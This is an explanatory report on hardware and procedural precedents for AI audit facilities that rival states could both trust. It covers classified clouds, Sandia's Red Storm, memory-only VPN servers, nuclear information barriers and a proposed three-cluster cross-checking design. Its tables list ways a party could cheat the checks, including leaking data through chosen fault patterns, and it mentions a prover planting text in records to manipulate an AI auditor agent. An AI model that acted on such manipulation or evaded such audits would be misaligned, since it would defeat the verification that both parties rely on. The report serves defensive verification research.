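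All these clouds keep data by design, because their customers need databases, archives and backups. Google's version has flash storage built in and can copy data to a second datacenter. The operators protect stored data with encryption and guards, and sanitize or destroy old drives. They do not claim that cutting the power would erase all secret data in the building.

Google also makes a portable "air-gapped appliance" that the American military can use under Defense Department cloud security rules. According to Google Cloud, the customer has sole custody of the hardware and shares it with nobody. The keys to its encrypted drives depend on USB tokens, which must travel separately from the machine. The customer must remove the drives and tokens before sending an appliance back for maintenance. An audit facility could use the same arrangement to return hardware to its owner. However, the instructions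 cover only the drives and tokens, so any flash chips on the circuit boards go back to Google with whatever data they hold.

The appliance is also less isolated than its name suggests. It has a connected mode for working with Google's ordinary cloud. Even outside that mode, customers have to connect it from time to time to set its clock from their own network and transfer its logs to a central server. A firewall blocks all external traffic until the customer permits some of it. The appliance meets NIST's definition of an air gap only while it is disconnected.

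AI companies are now moving into the same market. CoreWeave, which rents accelerators to AI developers, announced in July 2026 that it would run its cloud inside secure facilities for American intelligence and defence agencies. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reports that the defence contractor Leidos will handle the accreditation, which a commercial cloud company cannot easily do by itself. This would put large AI clusters in SCIFs, but the agencies using them would trust the inspectors.

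### How a classified site gets approved

An American operator generally needs one approval for the room and another for the computers in it. An accrediting official checks the room against ICD 705 if it is in an intelligence facility. The government follows NIST's Risk Management Framework for the computers. The *Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (2020) applies this framework to private contractors, whose classified systems the agency approves. Approval of a computer system under the framework is now called "authorization", though people still speak of accredited clouds.

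The process has seven steps.

1. The operator names the people responsible and defines the boundary of the system.
2. It rates how much harm a leak, a corruption of the data or an outage would do.
3. It selects security controls from a NIST catalogue to match that rating.
4. It puts the controls in place and describes them in a security plan.
5. An assessor checks whether they work as described.
6. An authorizing official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if so, lets the system operate.
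7. The operator monitors the system and reports changes.

In step 6, the official accepts a risk on behalf of the government whose secrets are in the machine, so the approval has limited value to anyone else. A rival state with its own secrets there would want to decide for itself whether to accept the risk.

The paperwork would be more useful to a rival than the signature. DCSA's manual has forms for a hardware list, a software list, a network diagram, a description of the controlled area, and logs of seals and maintenance, all of which a hostile inspector would need as a starting point. The manual also lets one organisation rely on another's assessment if it receives and reviews the evidence, so that it tests only what the original assessment left out. DCSA stresses that this "does not imply blind acceptance", but the practice still depends on the first assessor being honest. A rival would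 want to repeat most of the tests, and the operator might hesitate to hand over documents that would also help an attacker.

Approved systems have leaked even when their owners wanted them secure. In 2008 a worm on a USB drive got into classified American military networks. Two years later Chelsea Manning, an army analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from such a network, some onto a rewritable disc in a secure room.

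Outsiders usually learn only that an authority has approved a site and which standard it applied. The security plan and the test results stay secret for good reasons.

### One machine for several levels of secrecy

In periods processing, an organisation uses one computer for different levels of secrecy at different times and removes all data before each change. This is the closest routine practice to emptying a server after an audit.

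The 2006 edition of the Pentagon's security manual for contractors required the operator to sanitize the system between periods of use, for example by exchanging disks and powering down the machine and its peripherals, and to write the procedure into its security plan. Each period needed its own storage media, with separate copies of the operating system and other software. Otherwise a program altered during secret work could carry data into the next session. DCSA's 2020 manual includes a form for recording each upgrade or downgrade of a system.

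A more specific American security requirement, reproduced on the website ATO Pathways, covers video-conference units that join calls at different levels of secrecy. Staff must disconnect the unit from all power for at least 60 seconds, which is long enough, according to the rule, to discharge the memory and erase all data.

A sixty-second power cut is half as long as 3mdeb's slowest module needed, and far shorter than NSA's hour. It is probably adequate in a guarded office where the next user is a colleague with a lower clearance and no laboratory. It would not satisfy a company worried about a foreign intelligence service. It also does not erase data in flash memory, where a conference unit may keep its settings and call records.

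An advantage of periods processing is that a relying party could watch every step. In normal use, though, the operator's own staff swap the disks and record the swap. The rules protect against careless or curious users, but not against an organisation that wants to keep the data.

### Supercomputers with a switchable middle

The best precedent for diskless computing on secret data is a series of supercomputers at Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. Tomkins and Camp (2003), in *Architectural Requirements for the Red Storm Computing System*, explain why Sandia wanted one machine for both classified and unclassified work. Programmers wrote almost all the simulation software on the unclassified side, but much of the calculation was classified. Sandia also had to provide large-scale unclassified computing to outside partners. Tomkins and Camp thought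 the only practical solution was to switch a large part of one machine between the two sides.

Switching a computer between classified and unclassified work by changing its disks seems to go back at least to the Intel Paragon of the early 1990s. Most of its nodes, the individual computers that made up the machine, had no disks. According to the IT History Society's *Intel Paragon XP/E*, operators could therefore disconnect the nodes that served the classified disks and attach an unclassified set in their place.

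Intel then built ASCI Red, which in December 1996 became the first computer to exceed a trillion calculations per second on the standard speed test. Mattson and Henry's *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer* describes a Department of Energy rule under which a disk that had ever held classified data could never again be attached to an outside network. ASCI Red therefore had two one-terabyte disk systems at opposite ends of a row of cabinets, with most of its 4,536 computing nodes in between.

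Near each end were "disconnect cabinets", where staff could unplug the cables joining that end to the rest of the machine. Mattson and Henry write in *The ASCI Option Red Supercomputer* that one of the two sets would be disconnected in normal operation, so that the machine ran as two separate computers. Staff moved the middle from one side to the other by disconnecting it at one end and connecting it at the other, while the classified disks stayed where they were.

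Cray built the successor, Red Storm, to Sandia's design, and it ran from 2005 to 2012. In the original layout, described in Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Storm* (2006), each end had 2,688 computing processors and the switchable middle had 4,992, so either side could use about three-quarters of the machine. Each side also had its own service computers and more than 200 terabytes of disk. Switching the middle section took about an hour, according to Tomkins's *Red Storm* (2008). Switch cabinets isolated the sections, and the service computers at both ends could keep running during the switch.

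Operators had to clear all the memory in Red Storm's middle section each time they switched it between networks. At the machine's original size, that section had roughly 14 terabytes of volatile memory. If the operators had not cleared it, the section could have carried data from one network to the other without being connected to both at once, like the switching devices once sold as air gaps.

Sandia National Laboratories relied mainly on hardware to keep secrets from persisting. Its specification called for no local disks and no non-volatile memory that users could write to. Tomkins adds that the switchable components had no persistent state that could be written from the classified side. After a changeover, only the volatile memory could still have held secrets. Staff presumably cleared it by cutting the power or restarting the nodes, but Tomkins does not describe that step or say how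 long the nodes stayed off.

A hostile inspector would have asked about Red Storm's management computers. There was one for every board of four processors and one for every cabinet, each running a stripped-down version of Linux. By those figures, the switchable middle contained about 1,300. Staff could also separate the management network, so it did not have to connect the two sides. But the specification only ruled out memory that *users* could write to. Sandia's engineers could presumably update the machine's firmware, so a rival would have had to assume that they might hide data there.

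Only the middle of Red Storm had no storage. *Red Storm Infrastructure* (Ballance, Noe and colleagues, 2005) describes separate classified and unclassified clusters beside the machine for displaying and archiving results, each with its own tape library. Failed classified disks could not go back to the manufacturer, so the contract required their destruction at Sandia. Encrypted lines at 2.5 billion bits per second also connected the classified side to the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories. A model of 560 billion bits would cross such a line in under four minutes.

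Red Storm's approval came from within the same system of laboratories and government. Tomkins lists as an advantage that the design was based on ASCI Red and therefore "familiar to NNSA". Using a familiar design is a sensible way to get a machine approved quickly, but it gives outsiders no independent evidence. They can still learn more about Red Storm than about any classified cloud, because Sandia published its layout, node counts and the principle of the switch.

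### Each customer brings its own storage

*Dark Storm* (Noe, Ballance and colleagues, 2010) describes an extension of Sandia's Red Storm that resembles an audit facility more closely. The extension was meant to offer the machine's full power to other national security agencies, which worried about mixing their data with anyone else's. The existing disks were inside the machine and served only its two permanent networks, so the team put the storage for the new work outside and connected it through a network switch.

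Under this plan, each customer would have its own file system, connect to the computer in turn, and still be able to use its data while disconnected. Sandia tested the arrangement with one external cluster and reached more than 12 gigabytes per second. Sandia ran Dark Storm for one user at a time, or for one team on a single project, because Noe and colleagues considered protecting the data more important than keeping the machine busy.

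For an audit, the company could bring its weights on its own storage and take that storage away afterwards. The computer in the middle would not need to store anything, and nobody would have to erase a shared disk. The company would still have to make sure that the computer no longer held its data, a check that Sandia's customers could leave to Sandia.

Isolation also complicates repairs. Noe and colleagues did their early testing in an unclassified environment so they could send log files of tens of gigabytes to specialists in Europe overnight and get suggestions back the next day. That kind of help is not available once a machine holds secrets. An audit facility could likewise be debugged with a harmless model before the real one arrives, but a fault that appears only with the real model would still be a problem.

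Of the nearly eighty Cray machines of the same family installed by 2010, only Red Storm had the switch. Running without disks was easier to copy. *Red Sky Supercomputer* (Robb, 2010) describes a later Sandia machine with 42,440 processor cores in commercial servers. Sandia removed the hard drives and booted the servers over the network.

### VPN servers that run from memory

A VPN service passes its customers' internet traffic through its own servers, so websites receive the server's address instead of the customer's. The service could record who connected, when and to what. Several companies promise not to, and some run their servers entirely from volatile memory to support the promise.

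In 2019, ExpressVPN introduced a system in which each server loads a signed, read-only image of all its software when it starts, and writes nothing to a drive while it runs. Restarting a server removes everything that has accumulated since it last started. The Swedish company Mullvad finished moving its VPN servers to a similar system in September 2023. These servers use no disks, and a small start-up program fetches the operating system over the network and checks its signature before running it. Mullvad still keeps account numbers and expiry dates elsewhere, because it needs to know who has paid.

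These servers meet only one of the two claims, at best. They exist to exchange data with the internet, so a server could send its connection records to another computer as it made them. Removing the disks protects customers from anyone who steals or seizes a server, but not from the company that chooses the software.

Both companies have paid outside firms to examine their systems. In 2023, Mullvad gave the security firm Radically Open Security full login access to two memory-only servers. The testers found security weaknesses but no logging of customer data. However, Mullvad had set up these servers for the test, and although they were configured like its working ones, customers had never used them. ExpressVPN hired the accounting firms PwC and KPMG. KPMG's 2022 report assessed the company's controls on a single date. Such audits can expose a mistake or an empty promise, and they give an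 honest company a reason to be careful. They are much less likely to catch a company that prepares two clean servers for the auditors and runs different software on the rest.

### What the police found

Police searches seem to be a better test because the company does not choose when they happen. Three cases are often cited or worth citing.

- Turkish investigators seized an ExpressVPN server while looking into the murder of the Russian ambassador in December 2016. ExpressVPN said that they found no records identifying the customer. The server predated the company's memory-only system.
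- At least six Swedish police officers came to Mullvad's office in April 2023 with a warrant to seize computers containing customer data. By Mullvad's account, they left with nothing after the company explained how its service worked. They did not examine a VPN server, and Mullvad had not yet finished removing the disks.
- Ukrainian authorities seized two servers from another company, Windscribe, in 2021. Windscribe said that they contained no records of customers' activity, but admitted that the disks held an unencrypted private key. Under some conditions, a thief could have used it to impersonate a Windscribe server. The company then announced a move to memory-only servers.

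The Windscribe case is a useful warning because the servers retained a secret even though the "no logs" claim was apparently true. The other two cases are evidence of the companies' restraint, but neither tested a memory-only server.

Even a seizure of such a server would reveal little. How much a search should change anyone's mind depends on a ratio:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(nothing found, if the company keeps records) / P(nothing found, if it keeps none)

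Suppose a dishonest company's memory-only servers forward all records to a computer in another country. If police unplug one server and take it away, they will almost certainly find it empty, as they would an honest company's server, so the search gives them almost no evidence about whether the company is honest. The Turkish search was more informative in this respect because a server with disks could have kept the evidence. Police would learn more from a memory-only server if they kept it powered and examined the running memory, or recorded its traffic for a while before seizing it.

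One clean server is also weak evidence about the others. By the sampling formula used for challenges, finding one randomly chosen server clean rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only that more than 95 per cent of the servers are bad. Ten clean servers lower that limit to 26 per cent. Police take a server that is in their country and that a suspect happened to use, so their sample is not random. After a clean result, a company could still begin recording one customer on one server by loading different software at the next restart.

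Inspectors whom a datacenter invites to examine one empty rack would have the same problem.

### The precedents compared

The table compares these systems against the two claims. The last column gives the strongest publicly known assurance for each, on a scale from a vendor's statement, through accreditation, to verification by a party that distrusts the operator.

| Precedent | No outside communication | No retention | Strongest known assurance |
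|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Secret and Top Secret clouds | No internet, but connected to government networks | Not claimed | Accreditation |
| NNSA's Secret/Restricted Data cloud | Connects many sites | Not claimed | Accreditation |
| Google's air-gapped cloud | Can run without outside links | Not claimed, storage and backup built in | Vendor's statement, plus accreditation where a government requires it |
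| Google's portable appliance | Blocked by default, with a connected mode | Drives removed before return, other flash not mentioned | The customer's own custody, under Defense Department rules |
| CoreWeave with Leidos | Planned inside secure facilities | No public claim | Accreditation planned |
| Periods processing | Depends on the network in use | Data removed between periods | Accreditation |
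| Red Storm's switchable middle | Separated from one side while connected to the other | No disks or user-writable flash | Accreditation |
| ExpressVPN and Mullvad servers | Not claimed, always online | No data written to disks | Vendor's statement, with paid audits |

No system in the table reaches the third grade for either claim. The parts of an isolated, diskless facility all exist, and Red Storm combined several of them on a large scale. But as far as the public record shows, nobody has proved both claims about one facility to a party that distrusted its operator.

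Lawsuits over software are a possible counterexample, since the parties are openly hostile. Under the Northern California federal court's model order for patent cases, a company shows its source code to the other side on a secured computer in a secured room, without internet or network access. The opponent's experts may read the code but not copy it onto storage media. This arrangement resembles an audit facility and works routinely.

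The court's arrangement works, however, because the owner of the code also supplies the computer. The owner therefore needs no proof that the machine is isolated, and the code can stay on its disk after the experts leave. The opponents must trust that the code they are shown is the code in the product. A judge can punish either side for cheating, which two rival states cannot count on. If the visitors brought their own computer, as the inspectors do in the opening example, the owner would need proof that it was isolated.

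Apple's Private Cloud Compute comes closer to giving outsiders proof, but it is online by design and its users must trust the chipmakers. Dark Storm's customers wanted strict separation from one another, but all relied on Sandia to provide it.

A true counterexample might be secret, since intelligence services cooperate in ways they do not publish, and two of them may have inspected each other's sealed computers. Such a facility would probably leave no public trace, so failing to find one is only moderate evidence that none exists. Even if one does exist, engineers designing an AI agreement could not learn from it unless a government released the details.

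## Facilities that two rivals can both trust

The closest public attempts at a sealed machine for two hostile parties come from nuclear arms control. When a state dismantles a warhead under a treaty, inspectors want to confirm that the warhead is real. A full measurement of its radiation would confirm this, but would also reveal the weapon's design. An information barrier is a detector that makes the full measurement inside a closed box and shows only yes or no.

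In a warhead inspection, the host, who owns the warhead, must be sure that the measuring device neither leaks nor keeps secrets, and the inspector must be sure that its answer comes from the measurement and not from a hidden switch. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. They write that in thirty years of research no system had satisfied both sides. An audit facility for AI records has the same two requirements, with the prover as host and the verifier as inspector.

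Each side has reason to distrust a machine the other built. If the host builds it and controls the room, "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light", as Glaser says in Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019). If the inspector builds it, the host has to worry about a hidden transmitter.

### CIVET and the order of custody

Sastre (1988), in *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*, imagines an inspector who may examine everything, may tell colleagues only one bit of information, and then forgets the whole visit. CIVET, a project at Brookhaven National Laboratory, would replace this person with a computer. Sastre wanted a nearly obsolete PC with no hard disk, no non-volatile memory and perhaps not even a battery for the clock. Its floppy drives could read the program but not write. Every measurement would take the same time, whatever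 the detector found.

The host would hold the machine before the inspection and could take it apart to look for transmitters. Both sides would watch it during the measurement. The inspectors would then take the machine home and search it for signs of tampering before accepting the result. A host that had rigged the machine would have to remove the evidence while the inspectors were watching, and the inspectors would have to plant any transmitter while the host had the machine.

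Sastre chose this order because the two sides stand to lose different things. If the inspectors find out a few days late that the host cheated, the delay does little harm. But a leaked weapon design is lost immediately and for good, and so are stolen model weights.

The inspectors can take the machine home only because it retains no data. An AI server has flash chips, which the prover would want to destroy before the server left the building. But those chips also hold the firmware, one of the first places the verifier would look for tampering. An AI audit therefore can't simply copy Sastre's schedule.

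Brookhaven built a prototype called CIVET in the early 1990s. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes a radiation detector connected to one custom circuit board, with no operating system. Four removable cards held all the software and data. The inspector supplied one of them, which contained a short check code for every word of the agreed program. The machine compared each word with its code before running it, and stopped if they did not match. The parties could check the chips by picking similar ones at random and taking them apart. *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier, 1999) reports that CIVET checked warheads and warhead components in American exercises and demonstrations.

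A Russian team then studied the design for ways to cheat. It liked the simple hardware, the detailed documentation and the lack of an operating system, but listed many possible attacks on such systems. Someone could disguise a memory chip as a capacitor, or imitate plutonium with a radiation source behind the wall. Altered software could give a false yes whenever it detected a radioactive label on the object. Most of the remedies were simple, such as giving everyone in the room special clothing and measuring the voltage with the power off to find a hidden battery. The software remained a problem because it relied on commercial compilers and libraries that the team had no description of.

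### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way for the agency to monitor plutonium that the two states had removed from their weapons programmes. Their detector was meant to check whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeded a threshold.

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the specification. The computers have no hard drives, and they keep programs in read-only memory and secret data only in volatile memory. If anyone opens the system during a secret measurement, a separate watchdog circuit cuts the power, which erases the data.

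The watchdog design also helps the inspector. The circuit shares no data with the measuring equipment, so the equipment gets no signal showing whether it is measuring a secret object or a test sample that the inspector may examine openly. This makes it harder to build a detector that works correctly only during tests.

American laboratories built two prototypes by 2000. The prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see diagnostic data, and the engineers lost a lot of time tracing them. Langner and colleagues suggest giving the host a private display of error codes. An AI audit would probably have such faults more often because its software is much larger.

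The partners never settled how both sides could accept the same equipment. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, explains that if the IAEA supplied a detector, the host would examine it by secret methods and might reject it without giving a reason or even returning it. If the host accepted it, the agency would have to check that the host had not altered it. The partners agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but the initiative ended first. American and Russian laboratories continued anyway and tested a prototype as late as 2010, to the satisfaction of Russian security officials. That dealt with the host's concern, but the IAEA would still have had to check the machine for itself.

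### The UK–Norway exercises

In 2007, Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began designing an information barrier together from inexpensive commercial parts. Each country built one prototype from the agreed design, according to Hoibraten (2011). The device showed a green light if fissile material was present and a red light if it was not. In an early exercise, radioactive cobalt replaced the fissile material.

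Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes later tests on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. The team also wrote two versions of the analysis software, one in a high-level language and one in assembly code, which is close to what the processor runs, to see whether one was easier to check.

The exercises with inspectors went less smoothly. In December 2010, Norwegians played the inspectors at a British nuclear weapons site. The hosts withheld the building plans and would not explain how the weapon containers were made, so the inspectors could not judge whether a seal would hold or whether the hosts could make the detector give a false reading. They left without a suitable inspection strategy. The two governments concluded that the parties must agree on detailed procedures for both people and equipment well before any visit. They call their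 barrier a research tool and say using it in a real inspection would be challenging.

An audit facility would avoid some of these difficulties because both parties could plan the room from the start. Delegates at a 2011 workshop thought a dedicated building might also help nuclear inspectors but might cost too much. Cost is less of a concern for a room with three racks.

### A processor from the 1970s

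Kütt and Glaser tried to avoid having to trust new chips by using a very old one. Their information barrier is an Apple IIe home computer with a MOS 6502 processor, which has only 4,237 transistors. Hobbyists have photographed the chip and rebuilt it transistor by transistor. Its designers in the 1970s could not plausibly have added a backdoor to defeat an inspection device that did not yet exist.

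The device records about 262,000 gamma rays, sorts them into 12 energy ranges and compares the counts with those from a reference object:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the measured count in range i, and Tᵢ is the reference count. A low total means the objects match. A measurement takes two to three minutes, and the program is only about 4,000 bytes. Kütt and Glaser made 150 measurements of a matching laboratory source and 150 with a weak extra source added, and the totals clearly differed.

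The 6502 is still in production, however, so someone has to show that the chip in the box is an old one or matches the old design. Kütt and Glaser suggest X-ray microscopy for this. The reference measurement is also secret, and somebody has to store it between inspections.

Such a processor is far too slow to repeat AI work. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion arithmetic operations for each token. At one million clock ticks per second, the processor would need 39 hours to compute a single token, even on the generous assumption that it completes one operation per tick.

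### Two rooms, one inside the other

An AI audit needs modern chips, so the parties have to divide control over them. Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters" that both sides can physically secure. A verifier that operates its own hardware can choose suppliers it trusts, run the same work on chips from different makers, and perhaps have a few chips made without a known flaw.

One way to share control is to put the verifier's machines in a room inside a larger one. The verifier locks, seals and watches the inner room, so that the prover cannot alter the chips to get a false verdict. The prover controls the outer room. It builds the shielding, owns every link through the outer wall and searches everyone who leaves.

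The prover cannot see into the inner room, so the verifier's staff could connect a screen there and read the prover's records. The parties could ban anyone from entering while records are in the machines, but then software has to do the whole audit. Baker and colleagues compare three kinds of auditor. A fixed test program is predictable, but its designers have to anticipate every trick. Human auditors can follow up on what they find, but they also remember it, so they might have to be volunteers who live in isolation. An AI agent can follow up too, and its memory can be wiped afterwards. Current agents are probably capable enough for much of this work, but both sides would have to trust the agent's judgement, and the prover could put text in the records to manipulate it.

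Another problem is that the verdict comes from one party's machines. If they report a violation, the prover can say that the verifier rigged them.

### Three clusters that check one another

Cankaya's three clusters, one each for the prover, the verifier and a third party, avoid this problem because each side computes the verdict for itself. The clusters should have different hardware and software so that a single flaw does not affect all three. Optical splitters send the same inputs to every cluster and copy each cluster's output to the others. At the exit, a device controlled by the prover re-times the verdict and sends it on as new light, as the Secure Gateway Device does with traffic. Another splitter lets the verifier's cluster check that this device has not changed the verdict.

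All three clusters must agree before anything leaves, so a false pass can get out only if the verifier's own cluster is wrong, and a false accusation only if the prover's own cluster is wrong. Neither side therefore has to trust the third party. With only two clusters, a disagreement would give no indication of which side was right. A third result suggests where investigators should look first, though it proves little if the third party favours one side. Majority voting would be a mistake because the third party could help one side outvote the other.

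Each party must still be able to trust its own cluster, which is difficult if the cluster contains accelerators made in a rival country. Cankaya therefore separates a simple, trusted controller from the fast, untrusted accelerators. The controller gives the accelerators the model and the customer's question, but not the answer that the prover claims the model gave. It then compares their answer with the claimed one. A rigged accelerator cannot fake a match because it never receives the claimed answer.

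The prover could try to get around this by hiding the answer in the other files it submits. The parties could prevent that by committing to the model's hash before the recorded work begins and keeping the accompanying settings very short.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose the verifier picks the hash from the earlier example, which covers 150 one-token packets from the answers to two customers. The table follows Cankaya's procedure.

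| Step | What happens | Who could cheat, and how | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Challenge | The verifier sends the hash in over a one-way fibre | The prover could substitute the hash of a harmless record | The verdict names the hash that the clusters checked |
| 2. Records | The prover hands in the questions, the answers, the model and its settings, and a splitter copies them to all three clusters | The prover could invent the records | Invented records do not produce the hash |
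| 3. Hash check | Each cluster rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them | The prover's cluster could report a false match | The other clusters disagree |
| 4. Repeat run | Each cluster runs the model again and compares the answers | The prover could name a permitted model that did not produce them | The new answers differ |
| 5. Screening | Agreed software judges whether the work was allowed | The prover could disguise forbidden work as something harmless | Perhaps nothing at the time, but better software could find it later |
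| 6. Comparison | The clusters compare their verdicts | The verifier's cluster could report a false violation | The other clusters disagree |
| 7. Release | The prover's device forwards the verdict at a set time, and both sides get a copy | The verifier's cluster could hide data in its light signal, or the prover could change the verdict | The new light carries no hidden signal, and the verifier's cluster sees any change |

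The prover fails outright if a record is missing or has the wrong hash. If the hash is right but the repeated answer is different, someone has to investigate, because the prover may have lied about the settings or a machine may have malfunctioned. The last step also needs an alarm so that the verifier's cluster can warn people outside if it detects an altered verdict, but the alarm must not give the cluster a way to send them secrets. Cankaya lists a secure alarm as an open problem for the network taps, and the audit facility has the same problem.

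A deliberate fault can leak information, because the verifier learns that an audit has failed. Cankaya counts one bit per fault and wants to limit the number of faults. But a cluster that can choose which audits fail can leak more. If the rules allow up to three faults in 1,000 audits, there are about 167 million possible patterns of passes and failures, enough to carry 27 bits. The parties should therefore set the limit very low or stop for an investigation after every fault.

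The screening step is the hardest to make reliable because the software has to judge what the work was for. The earlier steps only establish what the computers did, which has a definite answer. Cankaya describes an existing protocol in which an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". This limits the leak to two bits per question, but the auditor can still be wrong. The prover has to keep its records, so the verifier can have them screened again later with better software, which a cheat would also have to deceive.

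After the verdict, the verifier's and the third party's clusters still contain the prover's records, so someone has to erase the records or guard the clusters.

### Whether the comparison with warheads holds

Nuclear researchers failed to build a box that both sides would accept for a much simpler task than an AI audit.

| | Kütt and Glaser's detector | AI audit facility |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | 4,237 transistors | Tens of billions or more per accelerator |
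| Program | About 4,000 bytes | Gigabytes, including the operating system |
| Data in memory | Less than 1,500 bytes | Terabytes |
| Test | One fixed formula | Re-running models, and programs that may change |
| Output | Pass or fail | Pass or fail, perhaps with the hashes of suspicious records |

The audit facility resembles the nuclear precedent only in its output. No team of inspectors could understand the whole facility as well as hobbyists understand the 6502 processor, and both sides would have to review every change to the screening software. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence against any plan in which two rivals have to trust the same complex chip.

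It is weaker evidence against Cankaya's design, in which both parties inspect only the simple parts at the boundary. Inside the boundary, each party trusts only its own controller, which does little more than compare data and manage memory. Neither party has to trust the accelerators, as long as the boundary holds and the controllers check the accelerators' answers. Inspecting the simple parts is still a lot of work, but CIVET's reviewers could do that kind of work.

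AI records also have two advantages over warheads. Warhead inspectors must first establish that the object in front of them is a real weapon, which delegates at the UK–Norway workshop discussed as a separate problem, whereas the tap's hash already establishes that an AI record is genuine. The second advantage is that computers can in principle repeat a calculation exactly. Radiation arrives at random, so two measurements of the same warhead usually give different counts, and the parties have to negotiate how much difference to tolerate.

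### Where exact repetition matters

In practice, rounding differences get in the way, because the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each small number is lost in rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, they make 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. An accelerator adds huge quantities of numbers, and if a rounding difference changes one token, all the later tokens may change too.

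Cankaya's design needs computations to repeat exactly for three checks. The controller compares the accelerators' answer with the claimed one, the three clusters must agree with one another, and the recomputed traffic must match the hash. Without exact repetition, honest clusters could disagree, but tolerating small deviations would reopen the leak through the model's answers.

In Cankaya's solution, the prover avoids calculations whose order depends on chance and records everything else that affects the rounding: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model was spread over the accelerators, and how many requests they processed together. Only this last number changes from moment to moment. Another computer can then repeat the additions in the same order, even if it has different chips.

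Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model, using an emulator not yet optimised for speed. Speed could be a serious limit. One expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating an AI chip takes about 10,000 times as much computing, so one second of work would take nearly three hours. Reproducing only the order of the additions should take much less. The clusters also have to check only a small sample, and no customer is waiting for the answer.

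A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing anything about its secret inputs, could make the audit room unnecessary. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one accelerator to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 3,000 checks would take one accelerator 28 days, or 28 accelerators one day, which a government could easily afford. But such proofs use whole numbers and do not reproduce the rounding of AI chips, so their results would not exactly match the chips' outputs. Most systems also require the model's architecture to be public. Cankaya therefore keeps these proofs as a backup in case they improve.

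### What has been built and funded

Researchers have built several of the parts. TrustGuard, a prototype that Cankaya cites, puts a small trusted chip between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The chip repeats the processor's arithmetic and releases only the results it has checked. Its design is 3,543 lines of code. Another system, SAFER PATH, uses a small trusted processor to run programs across many untrusted ones. Its prototype used 30 identical processor cores on one chip, so it did not test the protection that different hardware would add. In a separate demonstration, an AI agent used measurements such as power draw and temperature to judge whether a cluster was training a model or running one.

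In 2026, Cankaya still presented the design of the complete audit facility as a working draft, and invited experts to look for mistakes in it before anyone tried to attack it in a laboratory.

Funding has been small. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on devices that would enforce or verify rules on AI chips. A further $2 million to $10 million was expected in 2025 for a wider range of hardware projects, not all of them about verification. At MIRI's price of $4 million per rack, the combined total would buy 1.5 to 3.5 racks.

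A first prototype could use three cheap servers from different makers, connected by real splitters and one-way links, to repeat the work of a small open model. This would be enough to test the cross-checks, the alarm and the handling of faults. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot projects of this kind and having the best available attackers try to break them before manufacturing the equipment in quantity.

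The Trilateral Initiative is a reason to start developing verification technology before there is an agreement. Mayhew describes a trap in which nobody develops the technology until governments are interested, and governments lose interest before it is ready. American and Russian scientists did not have a prototype that satisfied Russian security officials until years after the initiative ended.
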